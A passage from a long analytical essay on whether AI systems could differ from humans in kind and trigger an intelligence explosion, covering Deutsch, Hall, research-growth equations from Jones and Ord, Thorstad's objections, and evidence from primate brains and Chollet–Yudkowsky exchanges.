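Deutsch also claims in his book that humans and AIs will be equal "in every important sense". Häggström replied that by this reasoning he could not lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, since both are universal explainers. A commenter objected that Deutsch never said people were unbeatable, and Deutsch accepts that artificial people could be dangerous. The chess example is compatible with Deutsch's claim that every general mind can think the same thoughts, but it refutes equality "in every important sense",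 because two minds with the same range can perform very differently in a limited time.

### Whether people could catch up

The argument therefore depends heavily on the equalising technology. Deutsch told Sana that a fast AGI is simply an AGI with a fast computer, "and a human can have a fast computer".

An AGI benefits from a faster chip as soon as someone moves its program there, whereas a person has to exchange information with the chip through eyes, fingers or an implant, or else become an emulation. Emulation has so far got no further than a fruit fly. Patel doubted that anyone could easily expand the speed and memory of a brain, but the interview moved on before the two could debate this.

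In his 2011 book, Deutsch predicts better interfaces, leading eventually to add-ons for the brain, and expects people to hand the "perspiration" in their thinking to machines without minds. Such delegation can speed up their work only so much. If nine-tenths of a scientist's work is perspiration and machines make it instantaneous, the scientist works at most ten times as fast, because the creative tenth still runs at the speed of the brain. An AGI on hardware a thousand times faster than a brain would do the creative part faster too. Deutsch thinks language models have perhaps only doubled his writing speed so far.

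Hall calculated that a mind a thousand times faster than ours could do a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. If the technology to speed up humans arrived five years after the first such AGI, the AGI would already have had the equivalent of 5,000 years to think. It would lose some of that time waiting for slow experiments, as Deutsch acknowledged to Sana, but in pure mathematics someone who thinks ten times as fast gets ten times as much thinking done. Software design probably falls in between, because programs are quick to write and test but large AI systems take time to train.

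An AI could also be copied, an advantage that a faster computer would not give a human. Deutsch doubts this is worth much. He regards an AGI as a person who would own the computer it runs on and would rarely want a clone competing for the same work. When Sana's interviewers suggested a billion copies of himself, he thought two might be an advantage, but that people are valuable because they differ. His argument is about what free AGIs would choose in a labour market. A company that owned its AI system could copy it without its consent, and copies that work on different problems soon learn different things.

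Even if brain add-ons came in time, it is unclear who would be doing the thinking. Deutsch likes a remark, usually credited to Einstein, that "my pencil and I are more clever than I". Someone who multiplies on paper chooses what to write, can spot a mistake, and can use the answer in further reasoning, but someone who follows an AGI's advice may be unable to do any of these things. An add-on could resemble the pencil or the AGI, depending on how much of the thinking it did. One that did 99.9% of it would leave the original brain with almost nothing to contribute, which is what Hutter expected. Deutsch seems untroubled by this, since he expects our descendants in a million years to combine biological and artificial intelligence. But that prospect would do little to reassure people who want to keep pace with AI while remaining roughly as they are.

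### Hall's threshold for self-improvement

Hall uses "universality" differently, to mean a level of ability at which a system can improve itself without limit. Whether a system has reached that level is a separate question from whether it can run any program, how fast it runs, and whether people can build human-level AI. People might build a machine exactly as intelligent as themselves, and that machine might build another like itself, without either ever building a more intelligent one.

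The evidence against such a threshold is that nobody has seen a single mind or machine pass it. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. Human children learn very fast and then settle into a stable adult understanding of the world. For fifty years AI researchers tried to write programs that would keep improving themselves, and the programs always stalled. The most promising, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, searched for interesting concepts and useful rules of thumb, and made good progress before they stalled too.

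Hall nevertheless concluded that the threshold exists, mainly because of the example of science. Individual scientists forget, grow old and become set in their ways, but he sees no upper bound on what the scientific community can learn. Its members have different biases, so sooner or later someone's bias suits the problem. If people can build one human-level AI, they can build a community of them, and that community could improve itself without limit. Science may have a limit that nobody has noticed, but it is still better evidence about the threshold than the failure of AM and Eurisko, which were far less capable than any scientist.

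Hall suspected that an average person falls just below the threshold. He put the IQ a research scientist needs at about 140, and wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would only get a lot of work done, while one at 140 or 200 would take off. The numbers are guesswork, and Deutsch would reject the idea that people fall on different sides of any such line. Yampolskiy says nobody knows the minimum intelligence needed. He notes that humans already have access to their own source code, DNA, but do not understand how it produces their intelligence. An AI might find its own design just as hard to understand, and it's not obvious how far above human level it would have to be to understand it.

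In 2007 Hall found his conclusion reassuring, because assembling a community of research-level AIs would take time. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". But programming has been one of the areas where AI has improved fastest, and copying can turn one AI that is good at research into a community.

Hall concludes, much as Deutsch does, that if human intelligence is universal in his sense, machines will differ from us "quantitatively and not qualitatively". But the same premise makes an intelligence explosion more likely. If enough ordinary human-level minds can improve intelligence without limit, then machines need only match us to start the process, even if they never have a thought that we could not have.

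### Thoughts that may be closed to humans

The opposite view is that human minds can never understand some things. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls this "cognitive closure". A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. He argued that we may be closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. Deutsch told Patel that the astronomer Martin Rees holds a similar view about physics. On this view, just as apes cannot understand quantum mechanics, there may be something beyond quantum mechanics that extraterrestrials understand and we never could, however much hardware we added. Their brains would be adapted to those concepts, and ours are not.

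The case for closure rests largely on the comparison with animals that Vinge and Hutter also drew, which is less certain than it looks. Yampolskiy points out that nobody has spent thousands of years training a dog, and that some people who are missing most of their brain tissue have nearly normal abilities, so brain structures may be more flexible than they seem. Perhaps a dog with enough time could learn to play decent chess. He admits this is speculation until someone can test it on an accurate simulation of a dog.

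Deutsch's main reply is that an alien's special circuits would also be computers, so engineers could build equivalents and connect them to a human brain. This would remove a current limit on what humans can understand, but it does not show that we have no such limit. Rees could fairly say that a person who needs new circuits to understand an idea could not understand it before.

He also argues that claims of closure are bad explanations. Anyone who says that something is impossible should explain why, as mathematicians do when they prove that no procedure can decide a certain question. Calling it arrogant to expect to understand everything doesn't explain anything. Even if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still name it and study its properties. This argument is a good reason not to give up on a problem, but it is weaker evidence that we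 can solve every problem, since a mind with a blind spot might well be unable to explain that blind spot.

Hall argues from experience that our general ability to learn can get round limits in our innate abilities. Nobody can visualise a four-dimensional object, but mathematicians have found ways to represent such objects and predict their properties, and the work gets easier with practice. Hall also sees a problem with arguments of this type, which is that we can only cite limits we have overcome, and there may be others we are not aware of.

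Neither side has a proof. If closure is real, people would have one more reason to worry about machines that do not share it. But the AGI's 5,000-year lead does not depend on closure, so the lead would be a reason to worry either way.

### Deutsch on current AI

Deutsch does not think any present system is a general mind. *Knowledge Creation and AI*, Clifford Siskin's summary of a talk Deutsch gave some years ago, reports his points that progress in AI is not progress in AGI and that AI and AGI programs are opposites. He has kept to this view since, telling Sana that language models are very useful and will improve further but are "nothing like" an AGI. An ordinary AI pursues an objective set by someone else, while a person decides what to pursue. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he describes human thinking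 as "primarily about choosing motivations".

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test in which a future model, GPT-8, solves quantum gravity and can explain why it picked that problem and how it reached the solution. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. His answer is hard to reconcile with what he told Sana, that the sign of AGI would be a theory of what general intelligence is, which someone could then turn into a program, rather than anything in the machine itself.

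AI systems have since solved problems of comparable fame, though people chose the problems. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede list several from 2026: an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September, hundreds of other open questions in October, and the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, in November. They argue that a result people cannot understand is not a proof. The mathematician Levent Alpöge guided Anthropic's model Claude for months to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026), while most of OpenAI's 377 October results came from a single prompt each.

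In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) reports that a fellow researcher responded to the Riemann proof by saying that AI is still not creative, because no AI has come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. That criticism doesn't apply to Deutsch, whose 2019 essay already made choosing one's own objectives a mark of thinking. Deutsch also predicts in that essay that researchers who want an AGI will have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Yet the training that Salvaggio credits with much of the recent gain in mathematics works that way.

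These systems may still not be people by Deutsch's definition, but an intelligence explosion does not obviously require people in that sense. A company can set the objective "build a better AI system", just as mathematicians set the Riemann hypothesis as a problem, and a system that would never have chosen the problem might still solve it.

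## Feedback models applied to humans and to machines

An AI system that can build a better one will set off an intelligence explosion only if each improvement makes later improvements come faster. Economists have long studied a similar process, in which new technology helps people invent more technology, and AI researchers have borrowed their equations. The equations have terms for the number and productivity of researchers, how much extra researchers add, and how hard the remaining ideas are to find, but none for the kind of mind that does the research. A difference between people and machines therefore matters here only if it affects one of these terms or the time that a round of improvement takes.

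### The growth equation

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

yearly increase in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology or, for AI, some measure of ability. L is the number of researchers, and δ is each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the speed of progress depends on the number of researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, λ is below 1. At 0.6, doubling their number speeds up progress by only about 52%.

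The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing at the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, the same number of researchers will see the percentage growth rate fall by about a quarter each time A doubles, because the easier ideas have already been found.

If a fixed number of people do the research, L^λ is constant, and the yearly increase in A depends only on A^(1−β).

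If the researchers are AI systems and A measures how efficiently they run, the number a company can run is its computing power, C, multiplied by A. Software that halves the computing power each AI researcher needs lets the same computers run twice as many. Replacing L with C × A adds a factor of A^λ to the equation, so the yearly increase depends on A to the power 1+λ−β, and the extra λ is the only mathematical difference between the two cases.

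### What copying changes

This example uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, which are illustrative values, not estimates. With a fixed number of people, the exponent is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and in the long run A grows like time to the power 2.5. With software that multiplies its own researchers, the exponent is 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, and A follows a hyperbola, rising towards infinity at a definite date.

If both groups start at A = 1 and both begin by growing at 10% a year, the equations give these values:

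| Years | Fixed number of researchers | Researchers who multiply as A rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 13 |
| 30 | 7.2 | 98 |
| 40 | 10.9 | 3,125 |
| 48 | 14.6 | 9.8 million |
| 50 | 15.6 | Infinite |

The two columns would be hard to tell apart during the first few years, because researchers in both are equally productive, equally prone to duplicate one another's work, and face the same supply of ideas. Their thinking could be identical, and the columns differ only in how researchers are copied.

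*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one company could run about 20 million copies of an AI researcher, while leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and AI systems attempting research tasks used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

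Copying does not guarantee an explosion. If β were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the software exponent would be 0.8, and the percentage growth rate would fall even if researchers could copy themselves. The rate rises only if λ is greater than β, so that the gain from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

People can increase their numbers too. In Jones's model, if the number of researchers grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. With the illustrative values, 1% more researchers a year would sustain 1.5% growth in A. For much of history, better technology also supported more people, a feedback loop that the economist Michael Kremer has modelled. But a new human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce by 100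 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

The extra λ can also apply to people. L can stand for effective researchers, so that one person who does the work of two counts as two. If people could raise their own research ability in proportion to A, L would rise with A, and their exponent would also be 1.2. The difference between them and machines would then be how long each cycle of the feedback loop took.

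### Generation time

Generation time is the time one round of the improvement loop takes. Ord explains it with the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough that a smooth curve describes the volume well enough. But a round of AI improvement can take months or years, because developers have to design and train a system before it can help with its successor.

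Continuous equations can mislead when the steps are this long. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² a year. If the gains feed back continuously, A reaches infinity after one year. If they feed back only at the end of each year, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is always finite because only a finite number of rounds has taken place by any date.

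Ord proved a general result about such loops. Growth reaches infinity in finite time only if two conditions both hold:

1. The generation times shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
2. The gains from all the rounds together have no upper limit.

Both conditions are necessary. If successive rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite, however much each round adds. If the *n*th round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and even small, shrinking gains can make A infinite.

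In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions. As in Chalmers's "speed explosion", each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next, so rounds of 2 years, 1 year, ½ year and so on add up to 4 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the total can be finite even if speeds don't double each time. If the machines in the *n*th round are *n*² times as fast as the first ones, the rounds take 2 years, ½ year, 2/9 year and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years, but if they are only *n* times as fast, the total is infinite.

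Real generation times almost certainly have a floor. Suppose Solomonoff's rounds could never take less than a month. The first five would take just under four years, and after that speed would double every month, or grow 4,096-fold every year. This growth is exponential and never becomes infinite, but it would still be very hard to keep up with.

Ord thinks rounds of improvement probably have a minimum length, because the fastest loops improve only a small part of an AI system. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but better pretraining (the main stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He therefore sketches an explosion in which growth accelerates as AI takes over the research, settles at a fast exponential rate when rounds can get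 no shorter, and levels off as the systems approach some limit.

Even without copying, machines could also improve faster than people because their generations are shorter. Suppose a human feedback loop and a software one each raise ability by 10% a round. A human round takes 25 years, about as long as a child takes to grow up and train as a researcher, and a software round takes three months. Four rounds bring either group to 1.1⁴, or about 1.46 times its starting point, which takes the people a century and the software a year. After ten years, the first enhanced children are still in school, and the software has completed 40 rounds and reached about 45 times its starting point.

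Both loops in this example grow exponentially with the same gain per round, and neither reaches infinity in finite time. The danger comes from the 100-fold difference in their generation times. A treatment that made adults more intelligent would shorten the human round considerably, because nobody would have to wait for children to grow up. Three months may also be too short for a software round. Chan and colleagues note that the longest training runs can take at least that long by themselves, though developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without training one from scratch.

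### How large the returns are

A real software loop would accelerate if the ratio λ/β, which Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, were above 1, because growth in the AI workforce would then outweigh the increasing difficulty of research. If the ratio were below 1, progress would slow down even after full automation. The illustrative values give a ratio of 1.5.

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that research productivity had fallen in almost every area they studied. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

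This does not rule out an explosion, because chips improved so much during that time. Research effort grew by about 7% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year. Each extra 1% of effort went with about 5% more progress, a ratio of about 5. For the US economy as a whole, the same study implies a ratio of only about a third. Research on AI software would therefore be well above the threshold if it resembles research on chips, but well below it if it resembles research in the wider economy. Both ratios are too high for a software loop, because the study counted spending on equipment as well as labour, and the software loop adds only labour.

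Direct estimates for AI lie between these two. Chan and colleagues report that *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, gives central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last lies entirely above the threshold.

Chan and colleagues used the averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to work out how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of AI training about every four and a half months. With these values, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

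That value of λ is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ord's version of the equation does not allow λ to exceed 1, since researchers usually get in one another's way. If λ and β are both scaled down until λ is 1, the ratio stays at about 1.4 and progress still accelerates, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If β is right and only λ is lowered to 1, the ratio is just under 1 and progress does not accelerate.

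The estimates may be too high because computing power grew rapidly over the same years as the research workforce, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from bigger computers. But most estimates leave out gains from training after pretraining and from giving models better tools, which lowers them. Researchers are also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published in each subfield, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped. They describe the data and assumptions behind the whole debate as shakier than most people realise, and want researchers to run experiments instead.

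Other researchers have reached broadly similar conclusions. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues extended the model to several research sectors that help one another and added an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years.

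The model must stop fitting reality before the date at which it reaches infinity, because generation times would have to shrink to zero. The economic loop also works for people, since richer societies can afford more scientists, but money cannot quickly produce trained adults.

Better data might not settle the matter either. Ord points out that whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future course of the loop, and a few years of measurements cover only a small part of it. Growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months would look like the start of a hyperbola, but if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, A would never become infinite. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said he thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he takes the possibility seriously.

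### Yudkowsky on reinvestment

Nearly all the evidence on returns comes from human researchers, whose brains stayed the same throughout. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, built an argument on this fact in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He thinks the key quantity is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking power a mind gains by using its thinking to produce larger, faster or better-designed minds.

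When improvements are reinvested, the total gain can level off or grow without limit. Suppose each improvement leads to a further improvement half as large. The total is then twice the first improvement. If the fraction is nine-tenths, the total is ten times the first improvement, and if it is one or more, there is no limit. A small change in returns can therefore greatly change the total.

People have mostly used their thinking to improve things outside their heads, such as books, instruments and computers. Measured intelligence rose during the twentieth century, but not because scientists had redesigned the brain. On Yudkowsky's view, the record of human science shows what happens when nearly constant minds work on ever harder problems, but not what would happen if their discoveries also improved those minds. In the growth equation, human history corresponds to an exponent close to 1−β,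 so it is poor evidence about what would happen with an exponent of 1+λ−β.

This argument is a good reply to Chollet and Caplan, who infer from the human record that machine self-improvement will stall. It also applies to people and machines alike, since humans who could edit their own brains would be reinvesting in the same way. But it only removes an objection, because the returns on reinvestment could still be too low for an explosion. Yudkowsky had to look elsewhere for evidence that they are high, notably to the evolution of the human brain.

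Human discoveries also feed back into effective research labour to some extent, since a scientist with books and a computer gets through more research than one without. The feedback is weak because the scientist still does part of the work, and that part runs at human speed even when most of the job is automated. The same limit applied to Deutsch's proposal to delegate the "perspiration".

### Thorstad's objections

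The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) makes the most systematic case against explosive growth. Several of its objections apply directly to the growth models.

He argues that good ideas become harder to find, and cites the 18-fold increase in chip researchers. The equation already includes this effect as β, and chips are where progress outpaced the growing difficulty by the widest margin. The objection is stronger against an explosion that has to include drug discovery or the wider economy, where returns are much lower. The objection also makes it risky to assume that β will stay the same, because software research might look like chip research for ten doublings and then become much harder.

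Thorstad also argues that growth stops when any one essential input runs short. For AI research the obvious candidate is computing power for experiments. An unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would still have to wait for a limited number of computers to test their ideas. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out a version of this argument using a standard economic formula for combining two inputs. A parameter called ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is −0.2, so that researchers are a poor substitute for experiments, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. (If the formula gives the two inputs equal weight, the exact limit is 2⁵, or 32.)

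Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out a software explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether experiments must grow that much. Researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, and might learn to predict more. Davidson and colleagues find that, in their model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

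A limit of 30 times is not very reassuring, because a 30-fold speed-up would still fit a decade of software progress into four months. Ord similarly argues that a tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers of an explosion, even if the shape of the growth curve did not change.

Physical limits are another of Thorstad's reasons for doubt. Computers cannot become faster or more efficient forever, and the infinities in the models cannot happen. Defenders of the models agree, and claim only that a hyperbola might describe part of the growth. The size of an explosion would then depend on how far away the limits are. Ord lists several that could stop an explosion well short of the best possible mind, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. An explosion that ended at ten times today's research ability would change the world far less than one that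 ended at a million times, and the growth equation cannot be used to predict which is more likely.

Thorstad's most interesting objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. He cites research on tasks such as chess and weather forecasting, where exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

Whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength. An engine that gains the same number of rating points every year multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor every year, so one can describe its progress as linear or exponential. The choice between these scales does not affect whether growth reaches infinity, because if a number grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

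This answers the objection for chess better than for weather forecasting. People want a forecast to be right a certain number of days ahead, and if each extra day takes ten times as much computing power, no change of scale reduces the computing power needed. The same may be true of many things people would want from a superintelligence, such as predicting an election or the side effects of a drug. An AI system with a million times our resources might be only somewhat better than us at these tasks.

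### More researchers or better ones

The models can avoid this problem because they do not need to measure intelligence. Doubling an AI system's efficiency doubles the number of copies that the same computers can run, whether or not any copy is more intelligent than before. But this also means the models do not describe what Good and Chalmers had in mind. Ord says that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He regards it as a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that was more productive.

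A labour explosion does not require machines to differ in kind from people. Its millions of researchers could think exactly as a competent human does, like the inhabitants of Bostrom's MegaEarth. They could still overwhelm human institutions by doing decades of work in a year, and they would be just as hard to supervise if their goals were bad.

How much they could achieve without becoming more intelligent is less certain. Chan and colleagues observe that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. They also note that some problems must be solved in sequence, and that economists have tested these equations only on economies growing by a few per cent a year. If genius matters that much, adding copies helps less than it does in the models, and improving each mind helps more.

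The equation cannot settle how much genius matters, because it converts ability into a number of equivalent researchers. If a mind could do something that no number of lesser minds could do, the equation would still count it as some number of those minds. Such a model cannot represent Vinge's sped-up dog, which never has a human insight even in a thousand years, because in the model enough dogs always add up to a person.

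## What evolution and history show about differences in kind

The human and chimpanzee lines separated about six million years ago. Since then humans have spread over the whole planet, and the survival of wild chimpanzees now depends on what people do with their forests. Vinge used the gap between humans and animals to suggest how far machines might pull ahead of us. How well that comparison works depends on what produced the gap. It may have come from a new kind of mind, from only a larger mind of the same kind, or from a modest improvement in learning from others that let knowledge build up over thousands of generations.

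### A scaled-up primate brain

An African elephant's brain weighs nearly three times as much as a human's, so neuroscientists have looked for something else that sets the human brain apart, such as its size relative to the body or its large cortex (the outer layer, which handles much of perception and thought). Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, argues that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size.

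Suzana Herculano-Houzel's laboratory turns preserved brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counts the cells in small samples, a method she discusses in MIRI's *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014). Counts from other primates implied that a 1.5-kilogram primate brain should contain 93 billion neurons, and the human brain contains about 86 billion. The cortex makes up 82% of the human brain's mass but holds only 19% of its neurons, a share similar to that in many other mammals. *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (Neuroscience News, 2016) describes later research which found that the front of the cortex, often associated with planning, does not hold an unusual share of neurons either.

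Primates have an advantage over rodents because their neurons are about the same size in species with larger brains. A tenfold increase in neurons makes a primate brain about 11 times as large, but a rodent brain 35 times as large. A rodent brain the size of ours would hold only 12 billion neurons.

The human count comes from four men's brains. Older estimates by other methods add up to more than 120 billion neurons, which would put humans well above the prediction, though a fair comparison would need counts of other primates by the same methods. It is also unclear how much neuron counts explain. In 2009 Herculano-Houzel expected elephants to have far fewer neurons than people. Her laboratory later counted 257 billion in an African elephant, three times the human number, but only 5.6 billion of these were in the cortex, where humans have 16 billion. Long-finned pilot whales have about 37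 billion in the cortex, by a different counting method. Neuron counts therefore better explain why people outperform gorillas than why they outperform whales.

Even among primates, the same proportional increase in neurons can accompany very different gains in ability. Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, which have about three times as many as baboons. Gorillas do not rule over baboons or build anything baboons could not understand, while humans have walked on the Moon. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that it may jump when the number passes some threshold. A difference of degree in the brain could then produce what looks like a difference in kind in ability. But if one tripling can matter so much more than another, nobody can predict from these cases what the next tripling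 would do.

### Apes and children on the same tests

If humans simply had more general intelligence than other apes, they should do better at every kind of mental task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this prediction on 106 chimpanzees from two African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but were years away from starting school. Each participant spent three to five hours on the same 16 tasks. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward while the experimenter moved it. Others were about other individuals, such as following someone's gaze or solving a problem after watching someone else solve it.

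| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' aims and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children and chimpanzees both averaged 68% on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks the children averaged 74% and the chimpanzees 36%. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that these skills let children learn from their culture most of what adults can do and apes cannot.

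About half of the social gap comes from learning by watching, which the researchers tested with only three trials. Without those trials, the children's social average would be about 69% and the chimpanzees' 49%. Some differences between the species also cancel out in the physical averages. Chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to reach a reward (74% against 23%), while children were better at working out from a noise or a shape where a reward was. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the special human ability may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

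The comparison has two further weaknesses. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and the tests would have missed any general ability that humans develop after the age of three. Unlike the apes, the children had grown up in families that talked to them. Russell and colleagues (2011) later gave similar tests to apes that people had raised in a rich communicative environment. These apes did better than apes from zoos and laboratories, especially at communication, so part of the gap may come from upbringing.

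### Better brains or accumulated culture

Yudkowsky (2017), in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, emphasises how little had to change for humans to become so powerful, noting that they share about 95% of their genetic material with chimpanzees. He also argues that the returns to brain size increased during human evolution. A larger brain uses more energy, so natural selection should stop enlarging it once the benefit of extra tissue no longer outweighs the energy it uses. Over the past few million years that stopping point kept rising, so extra brain tissue must have become more valuable, presumably because brains were getting better at using it.

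The stopping point would also have moved if better food had made large brains easier to feed. "Valuable" here means leading to more surviving offspring, so a brain that was better at winning allies and mates could have been worth the energy it used without being much better at solving problems in general.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, puts more weight on symbolic language and on culture that accumulates across generations. He calls the resulting gap in understanding and technology between humans and chimpanzees "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". A species that can already build on its ancestors' knowledge may get better at it, but cannot acquire the ability a second time. On this view, machines could be far better than people at accumulating knowledge without differing from us as we differ from chimpanzees.

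Human prehistory supports the emphasis on culture, because a human brain was evidently not enough to produce rapid progress. Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* notes that their technology progressed extremely slowly for almost all of that time. Farming, metalworking, writing and cities appeared only in the last 10,000 years.

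Human culture depended on a biological change, since no other ape has built up anything comparable. Larger brains make it easier to learn from others, and a larger stock of knowledge makes a larger brain more useful, so brains and culture probably developed together. We cannot separate their effects using the history of only one species. That history shows that a fairly small biological change, without any designer, can lead to an enormous difference in power, but it does not prove that another such change is possible above the human level. Evolution's pace is also a poor guide to how long engineers would need to make one.

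### Chollet's case and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet's essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which Yudkowsky quotes at length, uses the argument from culture against self-improving machines. According to Chollet, intelligence develops only within an environment. Children who grow up without human contact never fully acquire language, and a clever person born 10,000 years ago would have had little chance to use their ability. Most of what people call human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions rather than in brains. Chollet concludes that it takes a whole civilisation to build an AI more capable than a person, and that a single AI, like a single human, could not build something more capable than itself. Civilisation has been improving itself for thousands of years, and Chollet thinks its progress is roughly linear because bottlenecks and the difficulty of coordinating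 more knowledge use up the gains.

Yudkowsky's main reply is to apply the same reasoning to chimpanzees. They too depend on their environment, and even the cleverest of them have never built a rocket, yet humans have. Anyone who uses this reasoning to rule out minds much more capable than ours should explain why it does not also rule out humans. The reply is a good answer to the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible, but it is weaker against the claim that one would be slow, since our species took 200,000 years to get from its first tools to rockets.

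Chollet also observes that people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky answers that the range of human ability is tiny compared with the range of possible minds. Sexual reproduction keeps the human range small by reshuffling genes in every generation. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have them all. Complex abilities therefore spread only when nearly everyone has the genes they require, and even Einstein had much the same brain as everyone else. So we cannot infer from human geniuses what a brain a hundred times as large, or ten thousand times as fast, could do.

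In his other examples, a single mind beats a large group. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries.

Neither game is much like science. A chess team has to agree on one move at a time, while scientists can divide a problem among themselves. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games inside a computer, with a perfect record of who had won, whereas someone testing a drug has to wait for patients to recover. Vinding adds in *When Machines Improve Machines* that AlphaGo Zero's few days of training came after decades of work on computer hardware and algorithms. A successor, AlphaZero, won only 28 of its 100 games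 against the chess program Stockfish and drew the other 72. These results show more about what a trained system can do than about how quickly one system can create a better one.

Yudkowsky imagines researchers who think a thousand times faster but have only ordinary computers to experiment on. He guesses that AI might then progress 50 times faster, since faster thinking would not remove every delay. If he is even roughly right, human brains are a major bottleneck in AI research, contrary to what Chollet claims.

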